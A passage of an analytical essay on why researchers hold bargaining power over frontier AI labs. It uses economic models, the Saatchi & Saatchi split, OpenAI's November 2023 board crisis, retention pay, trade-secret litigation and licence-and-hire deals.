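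Within days, British Airways and Mirror Group Newspapers also left, withdrawing accounts worth an estimated £120 million, according to The Media Leader's *BA & MGN Move Out Of Saatchi*, and the shares fell by about a tenth to 97p. In May, British Airways gave its £60 million account to Saatchi's new firm after a contest between four agencies, Hotten (1995) reported in *Maurice stays BA's favourite*. The old agency had held the account for 13 years. The tobacco company Gallaher and the retailer Dixons also moved.

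Zingales concludes that the fund managers mistook owning the shares for controlling the firm, and that the original company suffered severe damage. The size of the damage is less certain, because the account figures measure what clients spent on advertising, and an agency keeps only part of that. A director of the old agency told The Independent that, to the best of his knowledge, it had been losing money on British Airways, and that 80% of institutional shareholders had wanted Saatchi to go. He had reason to play down the damage, but the fall in the share price since 1987 makes the shareholders' impatience plausible.

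The case also shows that people can have the power to hurt a firm without being able to change its decision. The board removed Saatchi and did not take him back. Before the executives resigned, the chief executive, Charles Scott, had reportedly played down the harm a rival agency could do (The Christian Science Monitor's *Sacked Saatchi Brothers May Start Own Ad Agency*). To change the board's decision, Saatchi's allies would have had to convince the directors beforehand that clients would leave too.

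### Why investors cannot secure a claim on people

If a borrower doesn't pay, a lender can take the borrower's machine but not their skill. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1994) models an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money but can't make a binding promise not to quit. If the entrepreneur quits, the investor gets only the project's assets.

In an example from a working paper, Hart and Moore (1991) assume that a project earns 10 in each period and that its assets are worth nothing without the entrepreneur. Suppose the entrepreneur promises to pay the investor 8 in each of two periods and keep 2. After the first payment, the entrepreneur threatens to quit. Neither side can earn anything alone, so they agree to take 5 each from the second period. The investor receives 13 instead of 16, so an investor who had lent 14 expecting 16 would lose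 money. Hart and Moore conclude that some profitable projects never find funding.

The entrepreneur in this model can't earn a wage anywhere else, so their bargaining power comes entirely from being needed. The contracts also have no gaps, since both sides know exactly what the project will earn. Maskin and Tirole's objection therefore doesn't apply to this result, which requires only that people be free to leave their jobs.

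A lab's investors are better protected than the investor in the example because they can fall back on the weights, but this protection is weaker if they paid mainly for models that don't exist yet. A share price that assumes years of progress includes the value of future work that no researcher is obliged to do.

### Formal and real authority

People who stay in their jobs can also have power over decisions, because they know more than the people they report to. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A board can reverse its managers' decisions, but it will often choose not to if the managers are much better informed and want roughly the same things as the board.

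In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is good. At least one project would be a disaster, so a superior who has learned nothing won't pick one alone. Let *E* be the probability that the superior becomes informed and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. The superior's favourite project is worth *B* to the superior, and the subordinate's favourite is worth a fraction *α* of that on average. Before the cost of gathering information, the superior can expect:

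*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

Suppose a board has a 20% chance of understanding the options, its managers have a 90% chance, and *α* is 0.6. The board gets its favourite project 20% of the time, approves the managers' favourite 72% of the time, and does nothing the other 8%. It can expect 0.632*B*, most of it from projects the managers chose, so it has rather little real authority despite holding all the formal authority.

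If a board studied the options more closely, its managers would expect it to overrule them more often and would have less reason to investigate. They may also withhold information, since Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate does better when the superior knows less if their aims differ enough. This is a problem for a board that relies on its own staff for evidence that a model is dangerous, because staff who oppose a halt have a reason not to help the board justify one. Urgency and overwork weaken the board further. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait for the finished annual report usually have to approve it.

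The board's deference depends on how much harm it thinks a mistake would do. Suppose managers propose to release a model that the directors can't assess. The directors think there is a 90% chance that the release is worth 10 to them and a 10% chance that it does harm they value at 50. The average is +4, so they approve it, although they would refuse a release they knew to be harmful. If the possible harm is 100, the average is −1 and they refuse. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that an uninformed superior in their model always accepts the subordinate's proposal only because they assume that the subordinate's preferred option is at least as good for the superior as doing nothing. A board that fears a catastrophe can therefore refuse a release without understanding the details, but it will also stop many harmless releases.

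### How a threat changes an order

Directors may lawfully back down from an order if employees threaten to resign over it. Their duty of care includes considering whether a decision would wreck the company, and resignations would change what the company has left after the order. The threat offers the directors nothing, unlike a payment, which they couldn't lawfully accept. Employees' bargaining power over money can therefore become influence over safety.

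In the earlier example, the directors valued the halt at 30. Suppose they think losing most of the researchers would do 50 worth of damage to what they care about. If they put the chance of a mass departure at 50%, the expected damage is 25 and they order the halt. At 70%, it is 35 and they don't. The researchers might also rebuild the model for a competitor, which would reduce the safety benefit of halting it. If that possibility cut the value of the halt to 15, a 40% chance of departure would be enough to stop the directors from ordering it, because the expected damage would be 20.

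A threat to resign can work without anyone resigning, because the board doesn't give the order. An outsider can't easily tell whether the directors changed their minds about the danger or were afraid of losing the staff. Herbert Simon, whom Aghion and Tirole quote, wrote in 1951 that workers accept a boss's authority only within an "area of acceptance". Sensible directors try to learn where that area ends before they issue an order outside it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, add that a boss can always overrule a subordinate, so any authority the boss delegates rests on a promise not to interfere. A board that has let its executives decide every release for years will seem to break such a promise when it first intervenes, even if its charter allows it to.

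### What keeps staff from leaving together

One researcher's resignation rarely harms a lab much, so a serious threat to leave requires many people, and each of them has to guess what the others will do. Suppose a researcher values staying at 10, leaving with enough colleagues to form a working team at 14, and leaving with too few at 4. Leaving makes sense only if the researcher puts the chance that enough others will go above 60%. If the lab promises shares worth 2 to those who stay, that threshold rises to 80%. If instead a competitor offers everyone a job, so that leaving with too few colleagues is worth 9, the threshold falls to 20%. A public letter like the one OpenAI's employees signed in November 2023 also helps employees act together, because each can see how many others say they would leave.

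Saatchi & Saatchi's managers persuaded 40 people who worked on the British Airways account to stay, although Maurice Saatchi had asked them to join him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Rival Agency Is Next Chapter In the Saatchi Saga*. The airline still left the agency, which had kept most of the team but lost the few people the client trusted.

Researchers are also worth less away from the colleagues and tools they are used to. Zingales describes a firm as a web of specific investments around a critical resource, which a competitor starting from scratch can't reproduce at once. Someone who leaves alone loses the whole web, while a group that leaves together keeps its members' ties to one another and loses only the code, the weights and the colleagues who stayed. Researchers' dependence on one another therefore protects a lab against individual resignations but makes the departure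 of a whole team more dangerous.

Owners can prepare for the risk that employees leave as a group. Rajan and Zingales suggest giving employees shares only if they stay, and innovating fast enough that a departing group's knowledge is out of date before it can set up a rival. Rajan (2012), in *The Corporation in Finance*, argues that young firms have to standardise their work until even the founder is replaceable, because outside investors have little control until then. He adds that standardised firms are usually less innovative. Making all of a frontier lab's researchers easy to replace might therefore strengthen its board but make its next model worse.

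The weights also stay with the owner when staff leave, which is why the owner's share in the three-party example depended heavily on what the others could produce without the weights. Saatchi & Saatchi had no comparable asset. If its creative staff had left behind a machine that kept producing advertisements like theirs, British Airways would have had less reason to follow them.

### When staff power should be strong or weak

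| | Stronger staff power | Weaker staff power |
|---|---|---|
| Outside offers | An employer with money and compute will take the whole team | Offers go to a few individuals, or come without compute |
| Agreement | Most staff oppose the same order and know that the others do | Staff disagree, or can't tell what the others will do |
| Knowledge | A few people hold it in their heads | The lab has written it down, and several people can do each job |
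| Existing models | They will soon be out of date | They will earn well for years |
| Pay | Staff already own their shares, or the order would make the shares worth much less | Staff would forfeit large grants by leaving |
| Directors | They care mainly about the lab's growth | They would accept a smaller company |

If this account is right, a single resignation should seldom change a lab's policy, even if the person is famous. If most of the staff threaten to leave and an employer with compute has offered to hire them, the policy should change within days, usually before anyone has left. Researchers should also have more influence over what a lab builds next than over whether it withdraws an existing model, since the lab can withdraw one without them.

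Staff will use this power to pursue their own goals, which may not include safety. Researchers who fear a model could force a reluctant board to delay it, and researchers whose shares gain value from its sales could prevent a halt. This account of staff power would be wrong, or at least badly incomplete, if nearly all of a developer's researchers stayed after its board imposed an order that most of them opposed and a rival with plenty of compute offered to hire them all.

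## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the company's chief executive. Nearly all the staff opposed the decision, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them and had plenty of compute for their work. The board reversed its decision four days later. Many of the people involved have since given evidence under oath because Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's purpose. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026.

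### What the board was entitled to do

OpenAI was then a charity that controlled several for-profit companies. As Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, the charity's directors ran the whole group through one company that managed the others. Investors and employees had signed agreements that put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, even if that meant losing their entire stake.

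Only OpenAI's directors could elect or remove directors, and a majority could do so without notice or a formal meeting. Some investors considered suing over the dismissal but faced legal hurdles, according to The Star's *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* (2023). Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

The board had six members that autumn. Three worked for OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever says he had considered for at least a year proposing Altman's removal, but that it did not seem feasible until several directors had left and most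 of those remaining were not "obviously friendly with Sam."

The directors had much less real authority than their legal powers suggest. Toner and McCauley testified that they learned of ChatGPT's release in 2022 from screenshots on social media, according to GeekWire's account of the court exhibits. Toner was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed." In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board was unlikely to understand its options without help from managers.

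At the request of the three independent directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it only to those directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman heard about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever admitted that he had not checked Murati's accounts with several of the other people they concerned.

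### From Friday to Tuesday

The directors told Murati of their decision on Thursday evening. At about noon in California on Friday, 17 November, they dismissed Altman, removed Brockman from the board and made Murati interim chief executive. The vote was 4–0, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). In its announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples.

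Murati had warned Microsoft only minutes before Altman heard that he was being removed. That day Nadella assured customers, in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), that Microsoft had a long-term agreement giving it "full access to everything we need." By nightfall Brockman had resigned, as had OpenAI's research lead, Jakub Pachocki, and a few other researchers.

On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign.

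Sutskever testified that the directors held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea. He recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive," Toner most of all, and said the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly disputed his account after the transcript came out. A merger would have weakened the staff's bargaining position by giving the board another team of researchers when it was about to lose its own. But OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's machines, and Microsoft's investment gave it approval rights over mergers.

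Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. The board refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues," would join Microsoft to lead a new research team.

On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024), and Sutskever apologised for his part in the dismissal.

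The two sides agreed on terms on Tuesday. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman later told staff, in a message OpenAI published, that the company had not lost any employees.

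The staff had asked for the whole board to resign, but one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal kept his seat. Nobody could legally remove the directors, so Altman's side needed their consent, and the directors seem to have obtained some conditions in return. Their formal authority gave them some bargaining power, but not enough to prevent Altman's return.

### How the letter changed the directors' choice

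At the trial, Sutskever said he had changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He called his decision "a Hail Mary," meaning a desperate last attempt. Fortune (2026) also reports him saying that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. His account is the most direct evidence that the threat to resign worked. However, he had some reason to describe himself as a rescuer, because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. He also had only one of the four directors' votes, and a majority required three, so at least two other directors had to give way too.

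The timing also suggests that the letter swayed the board. Investors and Microsoft had pressed for Altman's return all weekend, yet the board appointed Shear on Sunday and gave way only the day after the staff signed. However, journalists had reported on Saturday that the board had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but a deadline then passed without a deal. Many employees were already talking of leaving by then, so the letter may have secured a concession that the directors had been close to making.

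The directors also disagreed about whether the mission required the company to survive. OpenAI's executives told them that the company would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that it could be consistent. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. A director who was ready to lose the company had little reason to fear resignations. But if the staff had gone to Microsoft, they would have continued similar work outside a charity's control, so even a director who cared only about safety might have preferred to settle.

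If the staff had stayed quiet, Altman would probably have left with a small group of colleagues, and Shear would have kept the job. OpenAI's employees showed the directors what they would lose while there was still time to avoid it. Saatchi & Saatchi's board, by contrast, suffered its losses only after its chairman had gone, when reversing the decision might no longer have repaired the damage.

### The employees' money

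The staff had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from employees, who had had few earlier chances to sell, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that after the dismissal outside investors began pulling out of such purchases and considered valuing their OpenAI shares at zero. The sale went ahead in February 2024 at about the expected valuation, nearly three times the previous year's.

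Aprill and colleagues remark that the letter might have meant more if its signatories had not stood to profit. The Harvard Law Review chapter calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's profits "superstakeholders" and argues that OpenAI had protected its board against ordinary shareholders but left it exposed to people who could cripple the company by leaving.

Money is probably not the whole explanation. Pachocki and others resigned on Friday, before they could know whether the share sale would survive or another employer would compensate them. Sutskever testified that he was not worried that weekend about losing his shares. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Without the share sale, some staff would still have signed out of loyalty, fear or anger at the board, but it seems less likely that 97% would have.

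Unvested shares normally give employees a reason to stay, but the board's decision to remove the chief executive had put the value of OpenAI's shares in doubt even for people who stayed. The shares therefore did little to protect the board and may have turned staff against it.

### The board's failure to explain itself

The directors never told the staff or Microsoft what Altman had been less than candid about. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement, and he called the board's handling "amateur city," according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. Others offered their own explanations. On Sunday morning Scott told colleagues that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman, which made the dismissal sound like a quarrel between two executives. Internal Tech Emails (2026) published his email in *The fate of civilization is at stake*.

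The directors could have said more than they did about why they removed Altman. In recorded testimony, Murati described her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Murati had provided much of the evidence against Altman and still signed the letter demanding his return, so her signature, at least, can't be read as a sign that she trusted him.

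Taylor and Summers later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

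The new board commissioned the review and published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence. But the review's main finding agrees with Toner's statement soon after the events that the decision concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company." Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. A board can therefore think it has lost the ability to oversee safety without having a specific fear about a product.

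Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the directors' inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. The directors had badly misjudged which decisions the staff would accept, a range Simon called the "area of acceptance", and their secrecy made this hard to learn. They were secretive because they believed Altman would stop the discussions if he found out. Their weak position made a surprise dismissal attractive, but it also left them without allies when they announced it.

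If the board had published its evidence on Friday, some employees might have hesitated and the letter might have had fewer signatures, but it is less clear that the outcome would have changed. The evidence was partly second-hand, Altman would have contested it, and even employees who believed it would have had to think about their shares. An explanation would probably have helped most with Murati and the other senior managers, whose support Shear would have needed to run the company.

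### Microsoft's compute and its licence

OpenAI depended on Microsoft's data centres, and Altman had once told an interviewer that its work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers, according to the Harvard Law Review chapter. Nobody has produced evidence that Microsoft threatened to do so. Nadella said publicly on Friday and Sunday that the partnership would continue, and at the trial he denied demanding Altman's return. Microsoft was a defendant, so it had an interest in that denial. But Musk's lawyers had good reason to show the court any threat to cut off OpenAI's compute, and the exhibits GeekWire describes contain none.

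Microsoft influenced the choice of the new board. On Tuesday, Altman texted its executives to ask what they thought of possible directors. Scott replied "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to her and another candidate because of their ties to competitors. Nadella's own suggestion, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board the following March. But Summers joined even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, considered him "too risky," and Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his advice. The texts show that Altman wanted Microsoft's approval but was willing to go ahead without its full support.

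Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology may have mattered more than its advice. In the earlier bargaining example, O owned the weights, T was the research team, and C was a compute supplier that could earn nothing alone. Suppose instead that C holds a licence and can earn 60 alone by running the existing model, while T and C together can earn the full 120. O then adds nothing to any group, so the same method gives O nothing, T 30 and C 90, even though O still owns the weights. OpenAI's nonprofit was in a stronger position than O because it controlled the ChatGPT brand, customer contracts and any rights that the licence left out.

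Microsoft was also exposed. Nadella testified that it had relied on OpenAI for much of its core technology, "taking a massive dependency" on the company, GeekWire reports. He feared a mass departure and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. He said that hiring OpenAI's staff "was definitely not my preferred thing," but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor.

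### Why the threat needed an employer with compute

A departing team needs compute as well as salaries, and Microsoft already owned the machines OpenAI used and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, including compensation for the shares they would lose. That is almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and an average of roughly $32 million per employee.

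The earlier example of a researcher deciding whether to resign shows how this offer and the threat to the share sale would have combined. The researcher valued staying at 10, leaving with enough colleagues at 14, and leaving with too few at 4. An employer's offer of a job to everyone raised that last value to 9. Suppose the board's order also reduces the value of staying to 6, because the shares may become worthless. The table shows how likely it must be that enough colleagues will leave for the researcher to prefer leaving too.

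| | No job offer for everyone | Job offer for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Shares keep their value | More than 60% | More than 20% |
| Shares lose much of their value | More than 20% | Any chance at all, even zero |

In the last case, the researcher doesn't need to count on colleagues leaving, because a job at Microsoft is better than staying even if few of them come too. These numbers are invented, and the real choice was harder, because many of OpenAI's employees did not want to work for Microsoft and may not have known how much of their shares' value it would replace. But the directors had to decide whether the staff would rather work for Microsoft than for a damaged OpenAI, and most of the staff plausibly would.

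If no company like Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff, the directors could have waited. Google and other competitors would have recruited the best-known researchers, while others looked for jobs or for investors willing to pay for years of computing. Some would have left anyway, and OpenAI might have lost its lead. But the 745 employees who threatened to leave would have had no single place to go, and each week of delay would have made it harder for them to stay united. Microsoft had enough compute and a licence to OpenAI's models, so it could make their threat believable over a weekend. Another company with enough compute could have made the same offer, but without a licence it would have had to wait for the team to rebuild the models.

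Microsoft's compute could matter without any threat to switch it off, because Microsoft promised to keep supplying OpenAI while offering its staff somewhere to use the same kind of machines if they left. Continued supply gave the board little protection once the people who knew how to use the machines were ready to accept that offer.

### What one case can establish

The episode shows that a board with complete legal control can still have its decision reversed. It can't show how often this happens, because boards that expect a revolt may never give the order, and outsiders rarely hear about those cases. The four explanations all applied during the same few days, so nobody can measure their separate effects. The judgement that the staff's threat mattered most, and that Microsoft's offer made it credible, rests on testimony and timing.

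The theory predates the events by decades, and they fit it well. The staff's collective threat to leave for an employer with compute led the board to change its decision before most employees had left. But anyone who applies the theory to AI labs now already knows the outcome, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

A halt for safety might go differently from the dismissal. The directors had dismissed a popular leader for reasons they wouldn't explain, and they needed other people to run the company afterwards. A board that withdraws a model needs only enough staff to switch it off. Employees who feared the model might support the order, and directors who feared a disaster might tolerate more resignations than directors who had lost confidence in a chief executive. But a long halt would give employees more time to arrange a mass move to another company.

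OpenAI was also small enough in 2023 for one company to offer to hire all its employees. Hiring everyone from a larger lab with more valuable shares would cost much more, and an employer might hire only the few dozen people it most wanted.

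## What keeps researchers at a lab and what they can take when they leave

Since 2024, big technology companies have usually hired a few dozen people from a lab at a time, sometimes also paying to license the lab's technology. The value of such a group depends on what its members can lawfully bring with them and what they give up by leaving.

### What leaves and what stays

A researcher who resigns keeps what they have learned. Much of it is knowledge of what failed, such as a mix of training data that made a model worse, or a method that worked on a small model but not on a large one. A competitor might have to spend millions of dollars on compute to find this out. The researcher also has a sense of which experiments are worth running next, and knows which colleagues to recruit.

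When a researcher leaves, the weights, code, training data and reserved compute stay with the lab. A rich new employer can provide compute on the first day, but rewriting the code takes months, and new weights require a training run after that. Meanwhile, the researcher's knowledge of the old lab's methods goes out of date.

### Non-compete bans and trade secrets

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where an employer can't use a contract to keep staff from joining a competitor. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids "every contract by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession." The main exception covers people who sell a business. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* applies the rule regardless of where the employee signed the contract, and lets employees sue an employer that tries to enforce such a contract.

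Google DeepMind has more freedom in London to restrict where departing staff work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of its British staff had agreed not to work for a competitor for up to a year after leaving, while Google kept paying them. By the time someone who waits the full year joins a competitor, their knowledge is a year old.

In California, labs fall back on trade-secret law, which protects valuable information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Lawyers told Law360 that companies increasingly use trade-secret suits against competitors and former employees (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*). But in February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the largest suit between two frontier labs, which xAI had brought against OpenAI. Eight people had left xAI for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and xAI accused two of them of taking source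 code and other confidential material. Lin wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)).

Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, explains why trade-secret cases against a former employee's new employer are hard to win. Courts in some states will assume that an employee who takes a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California courts reject that reasoning because it would in effect turn employment agreements into non-compete agreements. The old employer has to show that the new one acquired, disclosed or used a secret. A company can discover that its customer list was stolen when a competitor starts calling its customers, but outsiders can rarely trace a stolen file to a particular ability of a finished model.

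A court order that xAI won early on also weakened its case. The order barred one of the two, the engineer Xuechen Li, from working at OpenAI, which then withdrew its job offer. Because Li never started there, xAI couldn't plausibly argue that OpenAI had used anything he took. xAI's amended complaint relied on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that complaint for good in June, reasoning that employers routinely ask candidates about past work (Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026)). Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing.

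Apple has made more progress in its lawsuit against OpenAI, which concerns consumer devices rather than AI models. *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Apple sued in July 2026, alleging among other things that a former employee had kept a company laptop and used a login bug to download dozens of hardware files. OpenAI and the two former employees Apple sued deny its claims. In October, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information and to have 14 employees' devices copied for examination, according to *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026).

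OpenAI countersued in November. It said 400 people had left Apple to join it, and that Apple encourages staff to mix work with personal devices and accounts so that it can later accuse almost any of them of theft (Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026)). The trial is due in July 2027.

So far, trade-secret law has mostly punished individuals. It gives researchers a strong reason not to copy anything when they leave, but a lab has almost no way to use it to stop a careful researcher. A memorised training recipe can also be a trade secret, though proving that someone used it is even harder than proving that they copied files.

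### Pay that depends on staying

Labs therefore rely on money to keep people. They pay researchers largely in shares that vest, meaning employees gain ownership in instalments and lose the rest if they leave. Suppose a lab grants a researcher $4 million in shares that vest over four years, and the share price rises tenfold in the first two. The researcher now owns $20 million in shares and would lose another $20 million by resigning, so a competitor would have to offer roughly that much to be worth considering. Once the grant runs out, however, a new $4 million grant at the current price would bring in only $1 million a year, down from $10 million, which gives the researcher much less reason to stay.

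Labs offer extra grants to keep researchers. In August 2025, OpenAI promised about a thousand researchers and engineers special awards, some worth millions of dollars, payable over two years. Its stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, according to The Wall Street Journal. In December 2025, competition forced it to drop a rule that new employees had to stay six months before any shares vested. Californian employers also can't easily reclaim a large bonus from someone who quits. Vaquill AI's guide to non-compete law lists a "stay-or-pay" statute among the changes for 2026. The statute bars most such repayment terms, although a lab may still recover part of a signing bonus from someone who leaves within two years.

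Shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash, and the company largely controls when employees can sell them. OpenAI arranged a sale of $6.6 billion of employees' shares in October 2025. Anthropic followed in February 2026 with an offer of $5 billion to $6 billion, open to current and former employees, according to *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026).

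OpenAI once used its control over shares to keep former employees quiet. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself, or risk losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

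Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision that allowed it to. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature on them. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises not to disparage the company.

Unvested shares give a lab influence over people who might leave. OpenAI's exit agreement extended that influence to people who had already left, including those best placed to tell regulators and the public about safety problems. OpenAI could have deterred them from speaking out without cancelling any shares, because each had to decide whether to speak before knowing whether OpenAI would cancel their shares.

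### Pay offers and moves between labs

In the summer of 2025, Meta set up a new laboratory and tried to hire its staff from competitors. Altman said that Meta had offered his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta executives disputed. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years after refusing half as much. Only a small number of people received these offers. In August 2026, Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers, excluding any shares (Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*).

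Meta hired several leading OpenAI researchers in this way, but at least two of them returned to OpenAI within about a month. Meta also tried, at first without success, to recruit from Thinking Machines, a lab Mira Murati had founded that year after leaving OpenAI. According to Wired, Meta approached more than a dozen of the lab's roughly 50 employees, mostly with packages of $200 million to $500 million over four years, and none accepted. Meta said it had approached only a handful and disputed the details.

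The team stayed together for only a few more months. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch joined Meta in October. In January 2026 two other founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with the researcher Sam Schoenholz, and more colleagues followed. This resembles the earlier example of a researcher who waits to see whether enough others will leave. Staff could turn down enormous sums while they believed the team would stay together. Each departure weakened that belief, and OpenAI offered colleagues they already knew and plenty of compute.

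SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2025) found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire is a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. Anthropic was growing fast and its shares were rising, so the figures can't separate attachment to its mission from the hope of financial gain. They also predate Meta's campaign.

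### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

A company that wants a lab's people and technology can buy the lab, but a merger may need approval from regulators and brings the lab's debts and lawsuits with it. Since 2024, several buyers have used a licence-and-hire deal instead:

1. The buyer offers jobs to the founders and the staff it wants most.
2. The lab's board grants the buyer a licence to its models or code, usually a non-exclusive one, so that the lab can go on using them too.
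3. The buyer pays the lab a fee, and the lab passes much of it to investors. Sometimes the lab also gives up any right to sue over the hiring.
4. The chosen staff resign and start work for the buyer.
5. The original company survives, with its charter, its name, its remaining staff and whatever the licence left it.

| | Inflection | Character.AI | Windsurf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | A chatbot called Pi | Chatbots that play characters | A coding tool |
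| Buyer | Microsoft, March 2024 | Google, August 2024 | Google, July 2025 |
| Who moved | Two founders and most of about 70 staff | Two founders and about 30 of 130 staff | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others |
| Reported payment | $650 million | $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion, including pay for the people hired |
| Investors | Received 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in | Sold their shares at a $2.5 billion valuation | Received about half of the payment |
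| Remaining staff | A small team under a new chief executive | About 100 people, who kept the product running | About 250 people, whose company a competitor bought three days later |

Windsurf's staff had expected OpenAI to buy the whole company for about $3 billion. That deal collapsed, their chief executive left for Google on a Friday, and many of the remaining staff stood to get little or nothing. The following Monday another AI start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy what was left, reportedly for about $250 million, and promised that every employee would share in the proceeds. Three weeks later it laid off 30 of them and offered the rest money to leave.

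Google paid almost ten times as much for about 40 people and a licence as Cognition paid for the product, the brand, the customers and the remaining staff. The comparison exaggerates the value of the people who left, because Google's fee also covered technology and its deal reduced the value of what remained. It still suggests that those people accounted for most of what buyers wanted.

In the earlier bargaining example, the research team and the compute supplier could produce 90 without the legal owner and 120 with it, so they would pay at most 30 for a licence. An owner whose team is about to leave has good reason to accept such a payment. If its directors refuse, the buyer gets the researchers without the code or weights. OpenAI's board could not refuse Microsoft a licence in November 2023 because Microsoft already had one.

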